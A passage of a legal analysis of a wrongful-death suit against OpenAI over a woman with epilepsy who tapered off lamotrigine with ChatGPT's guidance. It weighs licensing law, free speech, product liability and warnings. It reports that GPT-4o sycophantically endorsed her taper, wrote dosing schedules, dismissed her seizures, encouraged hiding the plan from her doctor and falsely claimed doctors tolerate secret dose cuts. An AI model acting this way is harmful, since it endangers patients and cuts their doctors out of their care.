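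Losing the presumption wouldn't end the negligence claim. The *Brown* court said that people who practise medicine illegally must still meet the standard of skill expected of those who practise it lawfully. If a California court applied that standard to ChatGPT, the parents could compare its advice with a competent neurologist's. They already have a useful witness in Nicholas Poolos, the specialist who said that taking Wan off lamotrigine would have been malpractice.

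California treats negligence per se as a way of proving negligence, not as a separate ground for suing, as a state appeal court explained in *Quiroz v. Seventh Avenue Center* (2006). If the parents have listed the violation as its own claim, OpenAI could ask the judge to merge it with ordinary negligence. That would reduce the number of claims, but the parents could still make the argument.

Wan's residence in Seattle could be a bigger problem for the claim. Section 2052 refers to treating the sick "in this state", although the part about diagnosing and prescribing doesn't repeat those words. OpenAI could argue that California's legislature meant to protect patients in California. Washington's licensing law is broader in one respect, since it includes people who "advise" about a disease by any means. But Washington has abolished negligence per se for most purposes, so a jury there may treat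 a violation as evidence of negligence but may not presume negligence from it. If Washington law governs this claim, a violation may be easier for the parents to prove but less useful to them.

### California's law on AI that claims a health licence

California also has a law on AI and medical credentials, Assembly Bill 489, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It extends existing bans on misleading professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems, so they can't advertise an unlicensed chatbot as a doctor. It also prohibits wording in an AI system's advertising or operation that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

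The whole taper took place after the law came into force, but the law probably doesn't apply to these chats. Nobody has reported that ChatGPT told Wan it was a licensed doctor or that one was writing its answers, and she knew she was using a chatbot. Sounding confident and well informed may imply expertise, but the law covers implying that a licensed person is involved. A message such as "as your neurologist, I recommend" would change the analysis, and the more than 270,000 messages could include one.

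Even then, the parents would have trouble enforcing the law themselves. Assembly Bill 489 leaves enforcement to the boards that license health professionals, such as the Medical Board of California, and to other enforcement agencies. It doesn't expressly let injured people sue. The legislature knew how to grant that right, because it did so in Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots from the same session. The parents could try to use a violation of Assembly Bill 489 as the basis for negligence per se or for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bloomberg Law, the Nelson suit includes a claim that appears to rest on Assembly Bill 489. The judge in that case may therefore decide whether private plaintiffs can use the law before the question comes up in the Wan case.

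Assembly Bill 489 could also affect how a court reads the older licensing law. OpenAI could argue that legislators considered medical advice from AI and chose to prohibit false credentials, but not the advice itself. If section 2052 already banned AI from giving individual medical advice, a ban on misleading titles would seem to add little. The parents could reply that legislators often add specific rules to general ones, and that the new law confirms that developers are responsible for what their systems tell users. Their reply is plausible, because laws against posing as a doctor have long coexisted with laws against practising medicine without a licence.

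### The free-speech objection

Because ChatGPT gave Wan only words, OpenAI could argue that punishing the company for them violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. There are no reports of OpenAI making this argument against the Wan family, but a Supreme Court decision from earlier this year makes it more attractive.

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law against conversion therapy, which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and applied a very lenient test. On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her by eight votes to one in *Chiles v. Salazar*. It held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech according to its viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have examined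 it more rigorously. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the required test is strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that it greatly reduces governments' power to limit what professionals can say to clients. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the majority's reasoning threatened many licensing and malpractice rules, according to *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment*, an article in a student law journal. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, called the question before the court "a narrow one", according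 to The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*.

Colorado's law favoured one view because it allowed counsellors to support a young client's identity but forbade them to try to change it. Section 2052, California's licensing law, applies equally to an unlicensed adviser who tells a patient to stop taking lamotrigine and one who tells her to keep taking it. A court could therefore accept all the reasoning about viewpoints in *Chiles* and still uphold section 2052 under a less demanding test.

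*The First Amendment in Therapy* points out that Chiles also stressed she only talked to clients and didn't prescribe medication. The family can argue that setting the dose of a drug is closer to prescribing than to conversation. OpenAI's lawyers might reply that this difference shouldn't be overstated, since ChatGPT also only talked and had no legal power to prescribe.

Federal appeal courts had already divided over similar questions. In *Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022), one court upheld a licensing law against a health coach who sold individual dietary advice, on the ground that the law regulated conduct. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), another court found that Texas was regulating speech when it stopped a veterinarian from advising pet owners by email without examining their animals, and ruled in his favour. The Florida decision is more helpful to Wan's parents,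 but a court would now have to decide how much of its reasoning still holds after *Chiles*.

The state's interest in the Wan case is unusually strong, because sudden changes to anti-seizure medicine can injure or kill. A court could also rule narrowly, allowing liability for managing one patient's withdrawal from a prescription drug while protecting general discussion of the drug. The free-speech argument is a greater threat to the psychology claim, because the speech the Supreme Court protected was talk therapy. If OpenAI won that argument on both licensing laws, the parents would lose the presumption of negligence but could still try to prove negligence without it. Their product claims would face a separate free-speech defence.

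## Whether ChatGPT was a defective product

The family's product claims don't depend on whether ChatGPT practised medicine. The California Supreme Court established strict product liability in 1963 in a case about a home power tool, and courts have usually declined to extend it to services or ideas. The parents therefore have to show that ChatGPT is a product before anyone considers whether its design was defective.

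Adam Raine's parents face the same problem, and BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use* treats it as a central issue in their case. In December 2025, McGuireWoods called the legal theories in this group of lawsuits "untested".

### A mushroom guide and an airport chart

In 1988 two people in California picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas and information in it. The judges feared that authors and publishers would hold back useful information if they had to pay for every error, even when nobody had been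 careless.

The mushroom hunters had compared their book to the charts that pilots use to land by instruments. Courts had held chart makers strictly liable. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the chart was defective because it showed the approach to Las Vegas airport in two views with different scales. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart left out a hill, and a California appeals court treated it as a product. The *Winter* judges accepted these decisions but called the charts "highly technical tools", comparable to a compass. They thought the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

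Wan allegedly took the doses listed in ChatGPT's taper schedule, much as a pilot flies at the altitude shown on a chart. But ChatGPT also gave her weeks of explanation and comfort, which is more like the contents of a book. OpenAI will probably argue that all of it was information and that Wan was hurt, if at all, by believing it.

The parents' best answer is that they are suing over the system that wrote the advice. Putnam printed the same text for every reader, whereas OpenAI's software wrote new text for Wan based on what she told it. If that software tends to agree with frightened users or has no working limit on dosing advice, the fault lies in something OpenAI designed and tested. This argument makes ChatGPT look more like a product, but it also requires the parents to identify a design flaw, because a bad answer alone would not be enough.

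### Rulings on chatbots and social media

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, accepted a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Moneywise describes the ruling more broadly, reporting that Conway found the chatbot was a product and not a service.

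Wan's parents could use the same reasoning to argue that the harmful advice reached her only because the design let it through. But Conway's decision doesn't bind a California court. She made it at an early stage, when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

In reply, OpenAI can cite an October 2023 California ruling by Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was handling the coordinated lawsuits against social media companies in Los Angeles. She dismissed the product liability claims, reasoning that the platforms were not tangible products and that the law on defective goods was a poor fit for the experiences people had on them. A month later, in the parallel federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland instead considered whether each feature resembled something tangible, and found that some,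 including parental controls, did.

Kuhl's ruling doesn't bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases either, but that judge is running a similar California proceeding in San Francisco and will take it seriously. If Wan's parents lost on this point, they could still claim negligence, though they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Kuhl allowed the plaintiffs to continue with negligence claims, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of those cases to reach a verdict.

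Washington law would make the product claims harder to win. Its product liability statute defines a product as an "object" that has intrinsic value and is capable of delivery, and software delivered over the internet does not fit that definition neatly. OpenAI has a reason, then, to ask the court to apply Washington law to this issue as well as to punitive damages.

### The two tests for a design defect

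If ChatGPT is a product, the parents can use either of two tests for defective design that the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an allegedly unstable high-lift loader. Under the first, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, a design that meets those expectations may still be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

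The risk-benefit test is unusually favorable to plaintiffs because once they show that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what consumers would have lost with it. If the parents proved that ChatGPT's design caused their daughter's death, OpenAI would have to defend the design with its own records and experts.

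The consumer expectations test is simpler, but a judge may not let the jury use it. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for products whose everyday use gives people a clear idea of how safe they should be. An ordinary driver expects a parked car not to explode but doesn't know how its frame should bend in a particular collision. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are like the bending frame, because it takes an expert to explain why a language model produced them. The parents could reply that no one needs an expert to know that a chatbot shouldn't help a person with epilepsy hide from a doctor that she is coming off her medicine.

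### Agreement, memory, warmth and reassurance

News reports don't list the features that the Wan complaint calls defective, but other complaints about GPT-4o are more specific. In Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, the lawyers allege that OpenAI designed updates to detect a user's mood and match it in tone and wording. They also criticise the model for ending replies with questions that invited more conversation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also object to the flattery and imitation of emotion. The states rely mainly on allegations that OpenAI misled the public about safety, so they have less need to prove that ChatGPT is a product.

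Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, is the best documented of these features. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it. In a passage quoted in the *Lines* complaint, the company conceded that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The BBC reported at the time that, according to one user, ChatGPT had praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI therefore had good reason to know, nine months before Wan's taper, that this kind of failure was possible. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the problem by removing the update. The parents would need to show that the version Wan used in January 2026 still had the problem, and her chat history may be the best evidence of that.

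Agreeing with users about medical risks has little obvious benefit. A chatbot can be polite and still tell someone that her plan is dangerous. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI would probably have to argue that it couldn't remove the model's tendency to agree without making it worse at other things.

Memory is harder to assess. If ChatGPT kept track of Wan's diagnosis, dose and job worries, it could make its advice more personal and so more persuasive. But memory could also have made ChatGPT safer by helping it connect her lost time and apparent seizures with the falling dose. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that a conversation can grow too long for the model to process, and that users may not know which parts it can still see. That could support an argument about consumer expectations, because someone who had sent thousands of messages might reasonably assume that ChatGPT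 remembered the important ones. Reports don't say which memory settings Wan used or what the model could see when it answered her.

ChatGPT's warmth is probably the weakest basis for a defect claim on its own, because many people like a friendly chatbot and a friendly tone would have done no harm if the advice had been sound. The parents have a better argument that the warmth and the bad advice together made the product defective. Wan had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, so she had more reason to believe it when it contradicted the warning signs in her own body.

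The false reassurance Wan received is easiest to judge by ordinary expectations. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from the suit involving a blood clot, quotes GPT-4o telling another user that resting in a recliner was "exactly what's buying your future". Reassurance can be useful because most headaches are harmless, but a person who reports seizures while withdrawing from an anti-seizure drug needs a different answer. Jurors could reach that conclusion without understanding how a language model works.

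### The Model Spec argument

The family's main design argument, according to Colliander, is that users can override the Model Spec's limit on medical advice but not its copyright rule. That would mean OpenAI protects copyright holders more firmly than patients. The published rules support only part of this argument.

OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them. The version in force during the taper was dated December 18, 2025. According to a copy of its opening reposted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the highest rules, called "root" rules, "cannot be overridden by system messages, developers or users". Below them are system-, developer- and user-level rules, then guidelines. Developers, usually businesses or programmers who build applications on OpenAI's models, can explicitly override developer-level defaults, but ordinary users can't.

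In the October 27 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI put respect for intellectual property at root level and the rule on regulated advice at developer level. The regulated-advice rule tells models to provide medical, legal and financial information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) presents the December revision as adding principles for users under 18, so the regulated-advice rule probably still had the same wording and rank in January. The rule was also at developer level in the February 2025 edition, according to a list thezvi published in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

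Under the written rules, Wan could not switch off the medical rule. A company building a health app could have done so, and so could OpenAI, which sometimes acts as the developer in ChatGPT. No developer could remove the copyright rule. But that difference would have affected Wan only if someone with a developer's authority had switched off the medical rule, and no report suggests that anyone did. If the complaint alleges that the rules gave users this power, OpenAI can answer by showing the judge the text.

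The text itself gives the parents a stronger argument, which is that GPT-4o broke a rule that applied to it. In OpenAI's example, a user feels dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. A good answer explains the possible causes and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is severe or frequent. OpenAI labels the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" a violation because it is a diagnosis. By that standard, GPT-4o also committed a violation, and a more dangerous one, when it told Wan that her confusion was her brain readjusting.

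A root rule on physical danger requires models to avoid advice that, if improper, "could result in immediate physical harm to an individual". OpenAI could argue that a withdrawal over 25 days doesn't threaten immediate harm, but that argument would be less convincing after Wan began reporting seizures. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of the mistakes its models might make, so it could hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

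OpenAI's best defence is its own admission in the Model Spec that "production models do not yet fully reflect" the rules. OpenAI can argue that the document sets goals and that missing a goal isn't a defect. But the admission also helps the parents, because it means OpenAI knew that writing a rule didn't guarantee the model would follow it. A company that knows this may need another safeguard, such as a separate system that checks replies for drug doses.

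The parents could also argue that ChatGPT had a manufacturing defect, though nobody has reported that theory in this case. Under *Barker*, a product has such a defect in California if it "differs from the manufacturer's intended result". A chatbot that breaks its maker's published rules arguably does. But the theory normally concerns one faulty item from a production line, and GPT-4o was the same model for everyone who used it, so a judge would probably apply the design-defect tests instead.

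### Whether a firm limit was feasible

A complete ban on medical advice would deprive users of a lot of useful help. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that, after rumours in late 2025 that OpenAI had imposed such a ban, its head of medical AI, Karan Singhal, said ChatGPT had never been meant to replace experts but could still help people understand medical topics.

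The parents therefore need a narrower limit, such as a rule against writing withdrawal schedules unless a prescriber is involved. The Model Spec already has a root rule like this for dangerous information, which permits neutral facts but forbids step-by-step instructions and calculations that would increase the risk. This makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have written a similar rule for medicines.

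A limit on unsafe dosing advice could be hard to enforce. A system can compare a song lyric with the original, but it may need weeks of context to recognise that dosing advice is unsafe. A user could also ask for one dose at a time or say that a doctor had approved the plan. The parents need evidence that a limit would probably have worked for Wan, who apparently described her dose, symptoms and plans openly, but they don't need to prove that it would have caught every such case.

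Several studies bear on the costs and benefits, and some tested GPT-4o itself:

- In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 doctors. GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, a newer OpenAI model, scored 60%. The test didn't cover anything like a month of daily advice on a taper, but it showed OpenAI eight months before Wan's taper that a much better model was possible.
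- Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Working alone, GPT-4o and two other models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than those who used their normal methods, such as searching the web.
- Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI. Clinicians who had a GPT-4o assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

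The Nairobi results are OpenAI's best evidence that GPT-4o's medical abilities had real value. But its users there were trained clinicians who could reject its suggestions. A limit that applied only when no prescriber was involved would have preserved that benefit. The British study suggests that ordinary users gained much less, though its participants discussed invented cases in single conversations.

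Research on chatbots' tendency to agree with users also points towards a feasible fix. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked models to write messages telling people to avoid a drug and take another one instead, although the two names referred to the same drug. GPT-4o complied every time. When the researchers told it that it could refuse and prompted it to recall the relevant facts first, it rejected most of the requests. This required changing only a few instructions, but the test is weak evidence of whether the improvement would last through a long conversation with a worried user.

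In a related argument, the family in the Nelson overdose case alleges that ChatGPT's personal dosing advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law argue in a press release that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT as "a de facto medical triage system". If OpenAI measured its models' performance on health questions because so many people asked them, it would struggle to call Wan's use unforeseeable.

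OpenAI has a serious safety argument against refusing. Some people will stop their medicine whatever anyone tells them, and stopping an anti-seizure drug suddenly is generally more dangerous than reducing it gradually, so a bare refusal could leave them worse off. The parents could accept this and still propose a safer reply, in which ChatGPT warned Wan not to stop suddenly, urged her to call her doctor or pharmacist, and declined to manage the taper. That reply would have kept the most important safety information and left out the personal schedule.

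### OpenAI's point that the model was an older one

OpenAI's remark that its newer models are better may help Wan's parents more than it helps the company on the product claims, because a better successor is evidence that a safer design was feasible.

Courts normally restrict evidence of improvements made after an injury, so that companies aren't punished for fixing things. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars such evidence as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct, but the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed a crash on an aluminium gearbox, and the court allowed the jury to hear that the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger iron. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous part in place, and risk more injuries and lawsuits, just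 to keep a change out of evidence.

Under *Ault*, the parents could support their strict liability claim by showing the jury safety improvements that OpenAI made after February 2026. The judge would probably tell jurors not to treat those improvements as proof of negligence, but the parents could use them to show that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI disputed that.

The parents may not need *Ault* to introduce much of the useful evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after users complained. Section 1151 doesn't restrict evidence of improvements that existed before Wan died, because they aren't later repairs. The parents can argue that OpenAI already had a safer model and kept selling access to an older one. This history also suggests that Wan was a paying subscriber, which would help her parents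 show the loss of money that the Unfair Competition Law requires.

OpenAI can respond that it restored GPT-4o because people wanted it, and that giving them that choice was a benefit. Wan could have selected a newer model. But demand for a product doesn't make its design safe, and there are no reports that OpenAI told subscribers GPT-4o was riskier for medical questions.

The retirement of GPT-4o is weaker evidence than its timing suggests. It took effect the day after Wan's death, but OpenAI had announced it on January 29, the day of her doctor's appointment, so it was not a response to her death. OpenAI said in the announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it can describe the retirement as the routine removal of an unpopular option. The newer models' behaviour would be more useful evidence for a jury. Experts could give those models Wan's messages and see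 whether they wrote the schedule. If the models refused, the parents would have a working example of a safer design. If they wrote it, the family's case for a safer alternative would be weaker, but their request for a court order would be stronger.

### The Section 230 defence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from many lawsuits over what other people post. It bars courts from treating a company as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

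This makes Section 230 a poor fit for the Wan case, because ChatGPT wrote the replies. OpenAI has nevertheless invoked it in *Raine*, according to news reports from November 2025. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Anderson of the Daily Journal that the law does not apply because "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested during a 2023 hearing about Google that AI-generated content might go beyond what the law protects, though his remark wasn't a ruling. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

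OpenAI could argue that its models learned from text written by other people and that Wan supplied the facts about her dose. But ChatGPT allegedly turned that material into a new plan, and a company loses Section 230's protection for harmful content it helps to create. The statute might cover a passage that ChatGPT copied directly from a website, though it would do little to protect OpenAI from liability for a plan that appeared on no website and applied only to her.

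If a court disagrees, the family can cite *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The federal appeals court for the western states let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's design of the app and didn't depend on what anyone had posted. Wan's parents can likewise describe ChatGPT's tendency to agree, or its lack of a dosing limit, as part of its design.

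### The free-speech defence to the product claims

OpenAI's First Amendment defence is more substantial. Unlike the Colorado law in *Chiles v. Salazar*, California's general liability rules don't single out any subject or opinion, but a successful product claim could still make OpenAI pay damages because of words. The judges in *Winter* had the same concern when they refused to make a publisher strictly liable for mistaken information.

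Judge Conway did not accept this defence in *Garcia*, saying she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had questioned whether a decision made by AI expresses a person's views. OpenAI can answer that its staff shape how the model responds, but that makes it harder for the company to deny responsibility for the responses. It can also rely on users' own right to receive information, which may be its better argument, since Wan clearly wanted the answers she got.

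The parents can cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, holding that the First Amendment doesn't permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". The station had encouraged specific, dangerous behaviour as it happened, which is closer to the allegations against ChatGPT than publishing a book is. But *Weirum* was a negligence case, so it doesn't answer the objection in *Winter* to liability without fault.

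A judge could reasonably treat the features differently. A missing safeguard or a system that loses track of a user's seizures can be a design flaw whatever opinions the chatbot expresses. Warmth and agreement are harder to separate from speech because they exist only in the words. If the judge allowed strict liability for the missing safeguard but required proof of negligence for the advice, the parents would keep their best design argument, and OpenAI would not have to pay for medical answers that were wrong but not negligent.

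## Warnings, terms of use and Wan's own choices

Besides attacking ChatGPT's design, Wan's parents allege that OpenAI failed to warn their daughter of its dangers. OpenAI will probably answer that it warned her many times. It can use the same warnings to argue that she shares the blame for her death, and that she agreed to limits on what the company could owe.

### What OpenAI had to warn her about

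California has two versions of the failure-to-warn claim. The state's Supreme Court explained the difference in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), brought by an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard. Under strict liability, he had to show that the manufacturer didn't adequately warn of a risk that it knew about, or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge at the time. It didn't matter whether a sensible company might have left the warning out. Under negligence, he had to show that a reasonably careful company would have given the warning. A company that judged a known risk too remote to mention could therefore win on negligence and lose on strict liability. If the judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, Wan's parents will have only the negligence version.

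Neither version requires a warning about dangers that ordinary users already recognise, so the parents' description of the danger matters a lot. Wan surely knew that stopping an anti-seizure drug was risky. The leaflet that American pharmacies supply with lamotrigine includes an instruction not to stop taking it without first talking to a healthcare provider. But few users would expect a chatbot to endorse a dangerous plan for weeks and explain away the seizures that followed. OpenAI would struggle to call that risk unknowable after releasing an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025 and acknowledging that August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

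The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT may have been less likely to refuse to give medical advice because Wan wrote to it in Chinese, according to 凤凰网科技's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation. No user could detect this weakness from her own chats. To show that it existed, Wan's parents would need test results from OpenAI or their own experts.

### The warnings Wan had

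Wan probably saw one warning every day. OpenAI has long displayed a notice below the text box telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, fifteen days before the taper began, and are more explicit. Users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's answers "as a substitute for professional advice" and to check that the answers are accurate and suitable before using them. Another clause forbids using an answer about a person to make medical decisions "about them". OpenAI could cite that clause too, although it seems to be aimed at insurers, employers and others who make decisions about someone else.

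The usage policies in force during the taper prohibited tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the October 2025 revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability, because ChatGPT would keep answering medical questions. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, also called the change a shift in liability and doubted anyone could yet know whether it would work.

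OpenAI has since narrowed the rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, bans "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice". A patient asking about her own dose wouldn't break it. The parents could argue that OpenAI had always meant the rule for businesses, but the January wording contained no such limit.

OpenAI states more plainly in its *Service terms* (2026) that it doesn't intend people to use its services to diagnose or treat illness. That clause comes from the November 13 edition, so OpenAI would have to show that it also applied in January.

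The most specific warnings were in the chats, where ChatGPT told Wan to see a doctor. OpenAI will want the jury to see all of those replies.

### When ChatGPT's replies contradicted the warnings

According to 凤凰网科技, ChatGPT at first advised Wan to consult a doctor, but over several hours of conversation in January it began praising her for adjusting the dose herself. When she said she distrusted doctors, it told her that their advice often came from avoiding risk and might not be best for her. Near the end, after she had cut her dose to zero, she asked whether she should start taking the drug again and slow down. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day.

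In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that overpromotion could cancel out an otherwise adequate warning. A woman had died of a blood disorder after her doctor prescribed the antibiotic Chloromycetin. The manufacturer had printed warnings about that disorder but had also promoted the drug heavily to doctors, and the court held that a jury could find the promotion had cancelled out the warnings.

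Wan's parents can argue that ChatGPT did something similar, and more directly, because the product itself contradicted the warning. The notice under the message box told her to check important information. The obvious person to check with was her doctor, but ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell the doctor about the taper. A general warning that some answers may be wrong also gave her no way to know which ones were.

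OpenAI can reply that Parke, Davis ran a deliberate sales campaign, whereas ChatGPT gave bad answers that the company had told users to expect. It can add that if every wrong answer cancelled the disclaimer, no disclaimer could protect a company whose product gives information. That is a fair objection to a broad rule, but the parents can ask the court to disregard the general notice only where a product repeatedly contradicts it about the same serious danger. A judge would probably let the jury decide whether to disregard the notice on that basis.

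In a related case, the pastor Scott Winters alleges in his suit over a blood clot that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but dropped this advice in later conversations. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* recommends keeping disclaimers visible throughout health conversations. An adequate warning for Wan might have been a message beside each new dosing schedule telling her to call her prescriber before changing anything, with an urgent version once she reported seizures.

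Her parents must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. California courts don't generally presume that a user would have followed one. OpenAI can point out that Wan carried on after ChatGPT told her to see a doctor. The parents' best evidence is the question she asked late on about going back on the drug. She had proposed the safer course herself, which suggests that a clear warning at that moment could have changed her mind.

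### The case that Wan shares the blame

Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer who worked on machine learning, so OpenAI can argue that she understood better than most people that language models make mistakes. She had lived with epilepsy since she was 14 and knew what her seizures felt like. According to 凤凰网科技, she herself raised the idea of reducing lamotrigine. She kept the plan from her doctor and declined the blood test that would have revealed it. Her many worried messages show that she knew something might be wrong.

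OpenAI might use her job to attack the failure-to-warn claim as well. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained users about dangers that people with their training should already know. The plaintiff was an air-conditioning technician who had inhaled gas produced by heating refrigerant.

But Wan's training is a weaker argument than it seems. She went on medical leave in 2021, the year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and she was on leave when Amazon told her in November 2025 that she would lose her job. If she was on leave the whole time, she had no professional experience with the technology as it existed in 2026. Machine learning is also a broad field, and working in it doesn't teach someone that a particular chatbot will mistake seizures for recovery.

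In their main reply, the parents allege that ChatGPT advised Wan to hide the taper and then praised her for refusing the blood test, which would make OpenAI partly responsible for the choices it now blames on her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised her to say nothing, but according to 凤凰网科技's summary, it approved of her keeping the plan from her primary care doctor. This difference matters because a jury would probably blame her more if she had thought of the concealment herself.

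An earlier episode could help either side. Wan wanted a lower dose of an antidepressant than her specialist, Nicholas Poolos, thought would work. ChatGPT suggested that she let him prescribe what he thought best and then choose her own starting dose. She asked whether she could cut the pills without telling him, and ChatGPT said yes, and that some doctors quietly accept this. Medical professionals interviewed by the New York Times had never heard of such a practice. OpenAI can use the episode to show that Wan was asking about secrecy well before the taper, and her parents can respond that ChatGPT had already told her, falsely, that doctors tolerated such secrecy.

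Her condition may also have changed how much care the law expected of her. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors compare a person with a physical disability to a reasonably careful person with the same disability. If Wan was having seizures and losing track of time, her later decisions deserve less blame than the one she made on January 16, when she was still taking her full dose. OpenAI would therefore have a stronger argument if it focused on that first decision.

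### How a jury would divide the fault

California reduces damages by the injured person's percentage of fault, a rule called comparative fault. Its Supreme Court adopted the rule for negligence in 1975 and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly died when his Opel hit a metal divider and he was thrown out through a door with an allegedly defective latch. The manufacturer offered evidence that he had been drunk, hadn't fastened his shoulder harness and hadn't locked the door. The court decided that a jury could reduce his family's damages for his carelessness, even though the family didn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Dissenting judges objected that a jury has no sensible way to weigh a person's conduct against a defect in a machine.

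*Daly* was a wrongful-death case, so it also shows that the parents can't avoid the reduction by suing for their own losses. Their daughter's share of the fault would reduce both claims.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a jury finds OpenAI liable, sets the family's compensation at $10 million and assigns Wan 40% of the fault:

| Claim | Jury's figure | Reduction for Wan's 40% | Amount owed |
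|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' wrongful-death claim | $7 million | $2.8 million | $4.2 million |
| Survival claim | $3 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Total | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |

In California, a family can recover some damages unless the jury puts all of the blame on the person who died. If the jury put 90% of the blame on Wan and set total damages at $10 million, Wan's parents would still receive $1 million. Washington follows the same basic rule, so OpenAI has little reason to ask the court to apply Washington law on this point.

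The amount could fall further if the jury also blamed a doctor, because California makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-financial losses, such as the parents' loss of companionship. Nobody has reported any claim against Wan's doctors, and it would be difficult to blame a doctor who asked for the right test.

### The limit on OpenAI's liability

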